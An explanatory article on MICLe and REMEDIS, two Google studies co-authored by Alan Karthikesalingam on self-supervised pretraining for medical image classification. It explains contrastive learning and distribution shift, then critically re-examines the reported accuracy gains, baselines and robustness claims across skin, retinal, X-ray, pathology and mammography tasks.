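# Alan Karthikesalingam and self-supervised learning for medical imaging: MICLe and REMEDIS

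## What problem were these studies meant to solve, and what was Karthikesalingam's part?

Between 2021 and 2023, a group of Google researchers published two studies on training computer models to recognise disease in medical images when experts have labelled only a few of them. *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications* (Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) introduced Multi-Instance Contrastive Learning (MICLe), which learns from several unlabelled photographs of the same patient. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general training method, REMEDIS, and tested it on six medical tasks. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the second study in 2023. Alan Karthikesalingam, a medical AI researcher at Google, co-authored both.

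### Labels and new clinics

A label is the correct answer attached to a training image, and in medicine labels are expensive. For the skin photographs in both studies, a panel of US board-certified dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. For the mammograms in the REMEDIS study, the label recorded whether a biopsy confirmed a cancer within 39 months of screening, so a hospital starting with today's scans would wait more than three years for its labels. Developers also often pay several clinicians to make the same judgement. According to the REMEDIS preprint, three to ten clinicians typically label each dataset to improve its quality.

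A model that is accurate where its developers trained it often loses accuracy elsewhere. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a system for reading thyroid ultrasound. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, fell from 92%, about the human level, to 84% at different hospitals. The usual response is to retrain the model on local data, so each new site has to collect and label its own images.

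The general name for the cause is distribution shift: a difference between the data on which a model trained and the data it meets in use. In a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, set out a checklist for recognising it. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* counts 14 scenarios in their list and sorts them under changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, had already collected cases that illustrate each kind:

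- **Technology.** A model for detecting hip fractures drew partly on which scanner had produced the image. A hospital with different scanners takes that cue away.
- **Population.** Some classifiers matched dermatologists at telling benign moles from malignant ones but did worse on skin of colour, because their training photographs came mostly from fair-skinned patients.
- **Behaviour.** Surgeons' ink marks on the skin raised a model's melanoma scores, and with them its false alarms. Its error rate would therefore depend on whether staff mark a lesion before they photograph it.

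Shift can also affect a model used at only one hospital. COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis at one US hospital. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to stop using the algorithm.

### The usual remedy: pretraining on everyday photographs

Developers with few labelled medical images seldom train a model from scratch. They first train it on a large collection of other images (pretraining), then on the labelled medical images (fine-tuning). The aim is a better encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The standard reason, given by Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, is that a model trained from scratch on few medical images may never learn good representations.

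Models were usually pretrained on ImageNet, roughly a million everyday photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes. Medical datasets are smaller, ranging from a few thousand images to a couple of hundred thousand. ImageNet models were freely available with their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, already set. But ImageNet photographs are a poor match for medical images. They usually have one clear subject, whereas the first sign of diabetic eye disease may be a few small red dots on a large picture of the retina.

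In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested the practice on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and found that it made little difference. On the retinal task, pretraining raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a standard network, only from 0.964 to 0.967. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means that every sick case is ranked above every healthy one. With just 5,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 gained more, from 0.922 to 0.946, but smaller networks still gained 0.003 or less.

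That result means pretraining could still help when labels are scarce and models are large, which is the case that interested the Google group. In the MICLe paper, Azizi and colleagues pointed out that ResNet-50 was the largest network Raghu's team had tried and that it gained the most from pretraining when there was little data. They attributed the weakness of ImageNet pretraining to the mismatch between everyday and medical images. Pretraining on labelled medical images would reduce the mismatch but bring back the expense of labelling.

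Self-supervised learning avoids that expense by taking its training signal from the images themselves, so it can use any archive of scans. Hospitals collect such images in routine care. However, Azizi and Culp (2023) acknowledge in *Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision*, a post on Google's research blog, that a hospital would need patients' consent and would have to remove identifying details before using the images.

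### How SimCLR learns without labels

Both studies rely on SimCLR, a contrastive learning method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). It trains a model to produce similar representations for matching images and dissimilar ones for all others.

For each of the N images in a training batch, the program makes two copies, then randomly crops and resizes each copy, distorts its colours and blurs it. The two copies of an image form a positive pair, and the 2(N−1) copies of the other images in the batch act as negatives. A batch of 8,192 images therefore gives each pair 16,382 negatives.

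The encoder turns each copy into its representation. A second, much smaller network, the projection head, then condenses the representation into a shorter list of numbers, z, usually 128 of them. SimCLR compares two such lists by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them when one reads each list as an arrow in space. The value is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For a positive pair i and j, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

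$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every copy in the batch except i itself, and τ, the temperature, is a number that the developer sets. The fraction is the share of total similarity that falls on the true match. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

A batch of two images gives four copies. Suppose the first copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its match and of 0.2 and 0.1 to the two copies of the other image. With a temperature of 0.5, dividing each similarity by the temperature gives 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2, whose exponentials are about 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22. The match accounts for 4.95 of the 7.67 total, or about 65%, so the loss is −log(4.95/7.67), about 0.44. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, about 1.10.

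The temperature sets how much near misses affect the loss. At 0.1, the value that worked best in the REMEDIS experiments, the same three similarities give a loss of only about 0.003. The model learns almost nothing more from negatives already so far away, and most of the training signal comes from images it still confuses with the match.

Training averages the loss over all positive pairs, in both directions, and adjusts the encoder and projection head together. Developers then discard the projection head and fine-tune the encoder on whatever labels they have. This worked well with few labels. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, Chen and colleagues' model included the correct class in its top five predictions 85.8% of the time.

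The choice of alterations matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues found that no single alteration was enough, and that combining cropping with colour distortion worked best. They argued that two crops of one photograph tend to share the same colours, so a network can match them on colour alone and learn little about the photograph's content.

The choice needs more care in medicine, because an alteration that is harmless on a photograph of a dog may erase signs of disease. The MICLe team left out the blur for chest X-rays, reasoning that it could remove the fine texture needed to read them, and left a full comparison of such choices to future work. The REMEDIS team kept the blur for X-rays and added a step that evens out contrast.

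SimCLR also doesn't use information about which patient an image comes from. If two photographs of the same rash are in one batch, it treats them as negatives and trains the network to represent them differently. MICLe instead uses two different photographs of one patient as the positive pair. REMEDIS keeps the ordinary SimCLR pairs but first pretrains the network on labelled everyday photographs.

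### Karthikesalingam's role

Karthikesalingam is the eighth of twelve authors on the MICLe paper, which gives contact addresses for five of the others. His part in REMEDIS was larger. The preprint lists him as one of four equal advisers, with Neil Houlsby, Mohammad Norouzi and Vivek Natarajan, and as one of three corresponding authors, with Shekoofeh Azizi and Natarajan. In Google's blog post, Azizi and Culp thank the same four advisers as the "lead senior authors". So he helped direct REMEDIS, but these roles don't show that he personally invented either method. Four other researchers developed SimCLR, and all four also signed the REMEDIS preprint.

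He had already written about the underlying problem in a 2019 paper by Kelly and colleagues, on which he is second of five authors from Google Health and DeepMind. The paper is a general review of what kept medical AI out of clinics. On performance at new sites, it cites a systematic review which found that only 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging tested their system on data from outside institutions. It also cites a study of chest X-rays in which one system, at one fixed threshold, had a specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) that ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

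The five authors expected that adapting a system to a new population would probably require "a degree of site-specific training". They thought the problem "may be less crucial" for image classification, which they counted among the simpler tasks, and that large, varied datasets from many centres might overcome it there.

The REMEDIS preprint, which Karthikesalingam and Greg Corrado also co-wrote, expresses more concern than the 2019 paper. It calls generalisation "a key translational challenge" for medical imaging itself and describes local retraining as potentially too expensive or impractical. Its authors could cite newer evidence, including a mammography system that did worse on local data until researchers retrained it. Both papers treat unfamiliar hospitals as a danger, but they differ on how far image classifiers escape it. Because both are joint works, neither position can be attributed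 to Karthikesalingam alone.

In a third joint paper, *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), with Karthikesalingam ninth of thirteen authors, took another approach to the same danger. They studied whether a model could recognise that an image is unlike anything in its training data and pass it to a human expert. They reasoned that a network trained with labels to tell two classes apart learns the features that separate them but isn't rewarded for keeping others, so it may miss the feature that makes a new image unusual. SimCLR is trained to tell every image from every other, even within a class, so it should keep more features.

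The team trained a network first with the SimCLR loss alone and then with an ordinary classification loss added. They then fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the representations of each known class, and treated an image far from all of these distributions as unfamiliar.

The paper opens with medical diagnosis, but every experiment used small everyday pictures. The team trained a network on the ten classes of a standard collection, CIFAR-10, using contrastive training and label smoothing, a simple adjustment that discourages overconfident answers. The network separated familiar images from those of a related collection, CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 0.929, against 0.811 without the two additions. Label smoothing alone reached 0.908 and contrastive training alone reached 0.909, so contrastive training was not responsible for the whole gain. Having learned cars and trucks, the model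 still often accepted pickup trucks and buses as familiar. The medical equivalent is a rare disease that resembles a common one, and Winkens and colleagues thought such near cases were the more frequent kind in practice.

The REMEDIS preprint cites this paper as one reason to expect contrastive learning to help with unfamiliar data. The support is indirect, because success at detecting unfamiliar images among everyday pictures is weak evidence that a model will diagnose correctly in a clinic when the scanner is unfamiliar. To detect the unfamiliar scanner, a model needs a representation that registers it, but a correct diagnosis should not depend on which scanner was used.

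## How does MICLe learn from several photographs of one patient, and how much did it add?

Each skin case in the Google dataset contains up to six photographs, which medical assistants took with ordinary digital cameras. MICLe forms its positive pairs from photographs of the same case.

### Three stages of training

Azizi and colleagues describe three stages in the MICLe paper. The network first learns from ImageNet photographs with SimCLR, without using their labels. It then trains on unlabelled medical images, first with SimCLR and then with MICLe if cases contain several images. Finally, the researchers fine-tune it on labelled medical images. Azizi (2021) notes in *Self-Supervised Learning Advances Medical Image Classification* that developers have to repeat the second and third stages for each medical task but can reuse the first.

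In the MICLe round, the program fills each batch with N cases instead of N images. For each case it then does the following:

1. It picks two different photographs at random. If the case has only one, it uses that photograph twice.
2. It randomly crops and alters each of them, as SimCLR would.
3. It treats the results as a positive pair, with the 2(N−1) altered photographs from the other cases as negatives.

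MICLe uses the same loss formula as SimCLR, and the two methods are identical for a case with one photograph. Each case supplies one pair per batch, so the loss no longer pushes apart two photographs from the same case. It still pushes apart photographs of different patients with the same disease, because the program has no diagnoses to match them by.

In the earlier example, two altered copies of one photograph had a similarity of 0.8, and the loss was about 0.44. Two different photographs of the same rash, one close up and one from further away, might have a similarity of only 0.4. With the same negatives and a temperature of 0.5, the exponential for the match falls from 4.95 to 2.23. Its share of the total falls from 65% to 45%, and the loss rises to about 0.80.

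Training lowers that loss by making the two representations more alike, so the model learns to discard whatever differs between the photographs: the angle, distance, lighting, background and sometimes the part of the body. Cropping and colour changes imitate some of these differences, but they can't turn a front view into a side view.

Besides the disease, the two photographs share the same person's skin and often the same room and camera, so an encoder can also match them on those cues. MICLe therefore trains an encoder to ignore the viewpoint, but does little to train it to ignore the clinic or the camera.

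### The assumption that a case shows one condition

MICLe works as intended only if all the photographs in a case show the same condition. If one shows eczema and another a mole, training makes their representations more similar, even though a classifier has to distinguish the two conditions.

The skin data largely met this requirement because *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), the source of the dataset, excluded cases with more than one condition. Azizi and colleagues ran the MICLe round only on photographs from their labelled training cases, which had passed that filter. MICLe doesn't use diagnoses, but dermatologists had to review the cases before anyone could remove the mixed ones. A hospital using an unreviewed archive would have to accept some pairs that show different conditions.

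Vu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MedAug*, measured how much bad pairs matter, using chest X-rays. They worked with CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients, and with MoCo, a contrastive method close to SimCLR. After pretraining they froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on 1% of the labels to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They then compared several rules for choosing positive pairs:

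| Positive pair | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two altered copies of one X-ray | 0.847 |
| Same patient, same imaging session | 0.876 |
| Same patient, any session | 0.859 |
| Same patient, different sessions only | 0.848 |
| Same patient, any session, same effusion label | 0.893 |

Pairing different X-rays from one session helped, but requiring them to come from different sessions removed almost all of the gain. Vu and colleagues suspected that some patients had fluid in one session and none in another, and that pairing those X-rays taught the encoder to treat sick and healthy lungs as alike. The last row supports this explanation, since the AUC rose to its highest value when they kept only pairs with matching labels.

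The pattern did not hold for every disease. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, pairs from any session scored 0.805, compared with 0.721 for pairs from a single session. MedAug also differs from MICLe in its contrastive method and in using the new pairs from the start rather than in an added round. Its results support the general idea of pairing images by patient, and of choosing the pairs within one visit, as MICLe in effect does with skin cases.

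### Where the 6.7 points came from

For the skin task, Azizi and colleagues had 454,295 unlabelled images and 15,340 labelled training cases. The model chose among 27 classes, one for each of the 26 most common conditions and one for everything else. The paper's main result is a gain of 6.7 percentage points in top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first guess is correct. The network, ResNet-152 (2×), had 152 layers, each twice the usual width.

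| Pretraining | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 63.36 | |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 66.38 | 3.02 |
| SimCLR on ImageNet, then on skin images | 69.43 | 3.05 |
| The same, followed by MICLe | 70.02 | 0.59 |

MICLe accounts for 0.59 points of the 6.66-point gain in accuracy, or about 9%. On a test set of 4,146 cases, that is roughly 24 more correct diagnoses. Replacing labelled pretraining with SimCLR on the same everyday photographs improved accuracy by five times as much.

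The models in the last two rows also trained for longer. SimCLR with skin images reached 68.30% on the ordinary schedule, so about 1.9 of the 3.05 points in the third row came with the skin images and about 1.1 with the extra training.

A fairer measure of MICLe is to compare it with SimCLR on the same network, images and schedule. Azizi and colleagues made four such comparisons, two of them with ResNet-50 (4×), a shallower network four times the usual width:

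| Network | Pretraining images | SimCLR (%) | MICLe (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (4×) | Skin only | 66.93 | 67.55 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 (4×) | ImageNet, then skin | 67.63 | 68.81 | 1.18 |
| ResNet-152 (2×) | Skin only | 66.43 | 67.16 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-152 (2×) | ImageNet, then skin | 68.30 | 68.43 | 0.13 |

All four gains are positive, which is some evidence that the effect is real. They average about 0.7 points. The smallest, equal to about five test cases, came from the same network and images as the headline result.

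Both the paper's text and Azizi's blog post quote only the largest gain, which the post gives as 1.18 ± 0.09. That margin is too narrow because it is just the difference between how much accuracy varied across training runs for MICLe (0.41 points) and for SimCLR (0.32). If the runs were independent, the combined uncertainty would be about 0.5 points. The gain of 1.18 is larger than that, but the other three gains are not clearly larger.

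The size of the gain depends even more on the baseline. The 6.7-point lead is over a network pretrained with labels on the usual ImageNet. The researchers also tested Big Transfer (BiT), a Google model pretrained with labels on the full ImageNet, which has 14 million images in about 21,800 classes. BiT scored 68.45% without seeing a skin image before fine-tuning, and the best MICLe model beat it by 1.57 points. On the ordinary training schedule, the same MICLe network scored 68.43%, nearly the same as BiT, so its lead depended on the longer training.

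BiT is not a perfect comparison either, because it uses a different network design and far more labels. But those labels are for everyday photographs, and somebody has already paid for them. A developer choosing a method in 2021 could have gotten most of the improvement by downloading a better pretrained model.

### Recognising unfamiliar diseases

MICLe showed a clearer benefit in another study Karthikesalingam co-authored. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) wanted a model to detect when a skin case showed a disease missing from its training data. They pretrained the same network design separately with SimCLR and MICLe, using the same unlabelled images. They fine-tuned each version on 26 common conditions, with 68 rare ones as examples of unfamiliar conditions to flag, and tested it on 65 other rare conditions.

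SimCLR and MICLe were about equally accurate on the common conditions, at 74.3% and 74.4%. But MICLe was better at separating unfamiliar diseases from familiar ones, with an AUC of 0.767 against 0.752. When the team changed the loss to treat each rare training disease as its own class, the AUC rose to 0.788 for MICLe and 0.772 for SimCLR. The results varied by up to about 0.01 between runs, so MICLe's advantage is modest.

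Roy and colleagues suggested that MICLe learns features of a whole case, which suits decisions about whole cases. But their best single model, with an AUC of 0.794, was a BiT model pretrained on JFT, Google's private collection of labelled everyday images.

### Chest X-rays

The second task tests only the SimCLR stages, because Azizi and colleagues did not run MICLe on X-rays. The model detected five findings in CheXpert images, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Pretraining with SimCLR on ImageNet and then on X-rays gave a mean AUC of 0.7729, compared with 0.7625 for ordinary supervised pretraining. This difference of about 0.01 is the "1.1%" improvement in the abstract.

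BiT scored 0.7720, less than 0.001 behind. So on this task, self-supervised learning on X-rays was barely better than supervised pretraining on a larger collection of everyday photographs.

### Training with fewer labels

The case for MICLe is stronger when labels are scarce. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned their skin models on 10% to 90% of the labelled cases. With ResNet-50 (4×), MICLe needed only 20% of the labels, about 3,070 cases, to match the supervised baseline trained on all of them. With ResNet-152 (2×), it needed 30%, about 4,600 cases.

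With 10% of the labels, or about 1,530 cases, the ResNet-152 (2×) models were much further apart than with full labels. MICLe scored 58.0%, SimCLR 54.4% and the supervised model 47.3%. MICLe's 3.6-point lead over SimCLR was about a third of its total gain over the supervised model. One plausible reason for the wider gap is that a model with plenty of labelled cases can learn during fine-tuning that two views of a rash belong together, while a model with few depends more on having learned this beforehand.

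However, most of the saving in labels does not require MICLe. In an appendix experiment, a ResNet-152 (2×) trained for longer with SimCLR alone matched the supervised baseline with less than 20% of the labels, fewer than the MICLe model had needed. All these comparisons used the ordinary ImageNet baseline as the target. BiT's accuracy with full labels was about five points higher, so matching it would have taken many more labelled cases.

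### New clinics and different skin types

The team also tested the finished models on data from other places without retraining them, which the paper calls zero-shot transfer. For X-rays they used ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the models' AUCs were between about 0.74 and 0.77. Azizi reports that self-supervised pretraining improved results more on the NIH images than on CheXpert, and that pretraining on both ImageNet and X-rays worked better than pretraining on either alone. This is a reasonable test of a move to another hospital, because the findings and the kind of image stay the same, but it covers only one such move, between two American collections.

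The skin test was harder, with cases from skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where malignant conditions were much more common than in the American training data. MICLe gained the most of the methods compared, but top-1 accuracy was only about 20% to 35% for all the models, including those that reached about 70% on the American data. The results support a ranking of the pretraining methods, but they also show that none of the models was fit for use in those clinics without further training.

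We also can't tell from this test how much of the drop came from the cameras, the patients or the mix of diseases, because all three changed together. The clinics may also have been less unfamiliar than they seem. Roy and colleagues, who describe their pretraining as similar to the MICLe paper's, used 271,433 extra unlabelled images, mainly from skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. If the MICLe team's unlabelled collection included pictures from the same clinics, the encoder was pretrained on images similar to those in the later test.

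Finally, Azizi and colleagues compared accuracy across skin types, a known weakness of earlier skin classifiers. The supervised model did worse on the rarer skin types in the data, while the self-supervised models performed more evenly. The researchers called this analysis exploratory, and it rests on few cases. Dermatologists grade skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, only types II to IV each made up at least 5% of the data. If the MICLe test set had a similar mix, each of the other types contributed fewer than about 210 cases, spread over 27 classes. The results justify a larger study of darker skin, but there are too few cases to show that the method closes the accuracy gap.

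## How does REMEDIS work, and how accurate was it at new clinics?

MICLe needs several images of the same patient, and not every medical dataset has them. The REMEDIS team wanted one method for all kinds of medical images, so they dropped MICLe, which Azizi and colleagues call "not generally applicable" in the preprint.

REMEDIS kept the SimCLR training on unlabelled medical images but changed the stage before it to use about 300 million labelled everyday photographs.

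### The recipe

REMEDIS takes its starting weights from BiT, a family of image models that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019). They pretrained similar networks on three labelled collections: the standard ImageNet (BiT-S), the full ImageNet (BiT-M) and JFT-300M (BiT-L). REMEDIS starts from BiT-L, while the MICLe paper used BiT-M as a comparison.

JFT-300M, the private Google collection, has 18,291 classes. Software assigned the labels, and about 20% of them are unreliable. The collection is useful because it is large and varied.

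BiT also replaces batch normalisation, which most image networks of the time used, with group normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales the network's internal signals by averages taken over a batch of images. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that this hurt transfer to new tasks, partly because the network carries averages from its old images over to the new ones. Group normalisation works within each image instead.

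REMEDIS then has two further stages:

1. **SimCLR on unlabelled medical images.** The network goes through the collection 1,000 times, on crops of 224 × 224 pixels. Each mammography case has four views, and the program picks one at random and makes both altered copies from it.
2. **Fine-tuning on labelled medical images.** This adjusts the whole network, often at higher resolution. Mammograms, for example, go in at 2,048 × 2,048 pixels.

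The study compares REMEDIS with two baselines. The standard baseline is pretrained on labelled ImageNet-1K photographs and the strong baseline on JFT-300M. Neither is trained with SimCLR, but both get the same fine-tuning and search for good settings as REMEDIS. The strong baseline is therefore close to REMEDIS without its middle stage, which makes it the better test of what self-supervised learning adds.

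The SimCLR stage takes a lot of computing. Pretraining the smaller of two networks, ResNet-50 (1×), on 200,000 images took about 24 hours on 64 cores of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs). Pretraining on collections of millions of images took up to seven days on 256 cores, roughly 25 times as much computing. The team could reuse a pretrained network for several tasks on the same kind of image, as they did for both pathology tasks. They could not train the larger network, ResNet-152 (2×), on pathology slides because it would have taken too much computing.

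### Six tasks and six kinds of change

| Task | Training data (labelled examples) | New data (test examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US teledermatology service (15,340) | Skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand (6,639) |
| Diabetic macular edema | Thailand (3,874) | Australia (612) |
| Chest X-ray findings | CheXpert, Stanford (201,055) | ChestX-ray14, NIH (1,998) |
| Lymph-node metastases | Breast cancer, CAMELYON16 challenge (216) | Colorectal cancer, Graz (1,289) |
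| Colorectal cancer survival | Graz, 1984–2007 (2,236) | Graz, 2008–2013 (168) |
| Mammography | UK (26,739) | Chicago (12,314) |

For Chicago, the preprint's text gives a different split of the same cases, with 7,059 in the test set.

Diabetic macular edema is a swelling at the centre of the retina. Doctors usually measure it with a three-dimensional scan, but the model must predict from a flat photograph whether the retina is at least 300 micrometres thick. The survival task is to predict whether a patient will die of the cancer within five years. Pathology slides are too large for a network to process at once, so the model processes 16,384 small patches per case, and another layer learns how much weight to give each one.

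The kind of change between old and new data varies greatly by task. In the survival task, both sets of data come from the same institution, but the new data are from a later period. Azizi and colleagues note changes there in equipment and clinical practice, but none in population or setting. The task therefore tests whether a model stays accurate over time, and provides little evidence of how it would perform at another hospital.

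In the metastasis task, the hospital, the scanner and the disease all change. A model trained to find breast cancer in lymph nodes has to find colorectal cancer there. The skin and X-ray tasks involve the same shifts as in the MICLe study. In the skin task, the source of the labels also changes, from a panel of dermatologists to biopsies. The shift is milder in the X-ray task, where software extracted the labels in both collections from radiologists' reports.

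The pretraining data described in the preprint include no images from the new test sources. For skin, the team used 207,032 unlabelled photographs, all from the US service, so the pretraining data do not overlap with the test clinics, as they may have in the MICLe study. Adding a hospital's own unlabelled scans to the SimCLR stage might help, but the team did not try this.

### Accuracy on familiar and new data

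Each cell in the next table gives the strong baseline's score, then REMEDIS's. The skin scores are top-3 accuracy and the rest are AUCs. The last column gives the scores after further training on all the labelled training data from the new source.

| Task | Familiar data | New data, zero-shot | New data, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.923 → 0.926 | 0.755 → 0.763 | 0.844 → 0.864 |
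| Macular edema | 0.891 → 0.902 | 0.718 → 0.731 | 0.755 → 0.816 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.816 → 0.833 | 0.785 → 0.798 | 0.825 → 0.835 |
| Metastases | 0.916 → 0.954 | 0.791 → 0.876 | 0.905 → 0.958 |
| Survival | 0.699 → 0.748 | 0.664 → 0.712 | 0.760 → 0.798 |
| Mammography | 0.869 → 0.870 | 0.711 → 0.725 | 0.734 → 0.750 |

REMEDIS scored higher in all 18 comparisons. The gain on familiar data was statistically significant in every task except mammography. The gain on new data without retraining was significant in all six tasks.

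For skin, an improvement of 0.008 on 6,639 cases means the right diagnosis was among the first three in about 53 more cases. The improvement for metastases is much larger. Given one case with cancer and one without, the strong baseline ranks them in the wrong order about 21% of the time, and REMEDIS about 12%.

This may be because the metastasis task had only 216 labelled training examples, so the model depended heavily on what it had learned beforehand. Another possible reason is that the unlabelled slides came from 32 types of cancer, whereas the only tissue in the strong baseline's training data was lymph nodes from breast cancer patients.

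The significance tests cover only part of the uncertainty. The team trained each model up to ten times and calculated confidence intervals from the spread between runs. These intervals measure random variation in training, but not how much a score depends on which patients were in the test set.

For survival, REMEDIS scored 0.712 on a test set of 168 patients, with a published interval of 0.710 to 0.714. If a quarter of those patients died of their cancer, the usual formula for sampling error would give a margin of about 0.10 either way. The difference between the two models is more certain than either score because both were tested on the same patients, but a gain of 0.048 on 168 patients is still much weaker evidence than the published interval suggests.

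### More accurate, but seldom more robust

A model can do better at a new clinic because it is better everywhere, or because it loses less in the move. Robustness usually means the latter. Subtracting each zero-shot score from the score on familiar data gives the loss:

| Task | Loss, strong baseline | Loss, REMEDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.168 | 0.163 |
| Macular edema | 0.173 | 0.171 |
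| Chest X-ray | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Metastases | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Survival | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Mammography | 0.158 | 0.145 |

The loss clearly shrank only for metastases. Mammography seems to come next, but that result depends on which of the preprint's figures one uses. An appendix table gives the strong baseline's score on familiar mammograms as 0.855 instead of 0.869, which makes the baseline's loss 0.144 and eliminates REMEDIS's advantage. The same table gives 0.883 instead of 0.891 for macular edema, which would make the baseline's loss slightly smaller than that of REMEDIS.

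Scores on different test sets are also not strictly comparable, because one set may contain harder cases. The scores after retraining give some idea of whether it does. On metastases, both retrained models did about as well on the new slides as they had on the familiar ones, so the new slides were probably no harder and the original drop came from unfamiliarity. In mammography, both models scored 0.75 or lower even after retraining on local cases, compared with about 0.87 in the UK. Most of that drop probably came from the American cases being harder to judge.

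A fairer measure is the gap between a model's zero-shot and retrained scores on the same new test set. For metastases, the gap is 0.114 for the strong baseline and 0.082 for REMEDIS. For macular edema, it is 0.037 for the baseline and 0.085 for REMEDIS. In the other four tasks, the two models' gaps differ by 0.012 or less. REMEDIS was more accurate than the baseline at every new source, but by either measure it clearly reduced the loss of accuracy from moving to a new source in only one task.

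### The "up to 11.5%" claim

On familiar data in the metastasis task, REMEDIS had an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.856 for the standard supervised baseline, pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and 0.916 for the strong one. Those are relative gains of 11.5% and 4.1%. The preprint's abstract reports an improvement of up to 11.5% "over a strong supervised baseline", but its appendix attributes that figure to the comparison with the standard baseline.

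REMEDIS's largest gain over the strong baseline on familiar data was 7.0%, in the survival task. On that task, the strong baseline scored 0.699, lower than the other baseline's 0.714, which REMEDIS beat by 4.7%.

The journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023), did not correct the wording. Its abstract gives 11.5% "with respect to strong supervised baseline models" and leaves out the word "relative", so a reader could take the figure for 11.5 percentage points. The absolute gain was 0.098 in AUC. Google's blog post, by Azizi and Culp, also repeats the claim.

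For new data, the preprint reports gains over the two baselines separately. Its zero-shot gains are up to 10.7% over the strong baseline and up to 15.8% over the standard one, both for metastases, and these figures match its tables.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

The team compared REMEDIS with BiT-L alone and with SimCLR alone to see what each stage contributes. They did not run SimCLR alone for macular edema or mammography because of the amount of computing required.

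REMEDIS beat both of its components in most comparisons, though a figure caption overstates this by saying that it outperforms both. In the skin task with the larger network, its lead over BiT-L alone was not significant on familiar data (p = 0.09) or new data (p = 0.14). In the main comparison, which appears to use different training runs of the same two models, the difference was significant (p = 0.01 in both cases). Because the results are inconsistent, the advantage over BiT-L in this task is small at best.

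SimCLR alone did about as well as REMEDIS on familiar metastasis slides, but REMEDIS did better on the new slides. With the smaller network, SimCLR alone beat REMEDIS on the NIH X-rays. Starting from JFT-300M therefore does not always help a developer who has plenty of unlabelled medical images.

That matters because Google has not released JFT-300M or the models trained on it. In a test on skin images, REMEDIS did best when it started from BiT-L, but BiT-M, which anyone can download, was competitive. An earlier paper Karthikesalingam co-wrote, *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, had similar results without SimCLR. On mammograms, X-rays and skin photographs, models pretrained on the full ImageNet performed about as well as those pretrained on JFT-300M.

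The preprint predicted that other contrastive methods would give similar results to SimCLR. Azizi and Culp later reported testing three alternatives (MoCo-V2, RELIC and Barlow Twins, which uses no negative examples). All three improved on the strong baseline at new sites for the skin, macular edema and X-ray tasks. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on unlabelled medical images in general, rather than from SimCLR in particular.

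In **self-training**, a "teacher" model learns from the labelled images and guesses labels for the unlabelled ones, and a "student" model then learns from both. The team tried this only on skin images. When self-training started from BiT-L and used the larger network, REMEDIS was only slightly more accurate, though the difference was significant. With the smaller network, REMEDIS was much more accurate. Self-training could reduce accuracy when it started from the standard baseline, perhaps because a weak teacher passes on its mistakes.

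REMEDIS also improved on the strong baseline with the smaller network, in all six tasks and on both familiar and new data. The larger network usually scored higher overall, but REMEDIS did not always clearly improve its results. On the Australian retinal photographs, the lead of the larger network with REMEDIS over even the standard baseline was not significant without retraining (p = 0.16).

REMEDIS also beat the strong baseline on two smaller sets of new data, retinal photographs from India and slides from a later CAMELYON challenge. In a separate task, the model had to draw a box around each cancer in a mammogram. Mean average precision, which rises with correct boxes and falls with false ones, increased from 0.805 to 0.855. That test used only mammograms from patients with cancer, so it doesn't show how often the model would mark a healthy breast.

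### Results for different groups of patients

A model can improve on average while getting worse for some patients, so Azizi and colleagues also compared results by age and sex for skin conditions, and by age and breast density for mammography. Density matters because it can vary with age and ethnicity.

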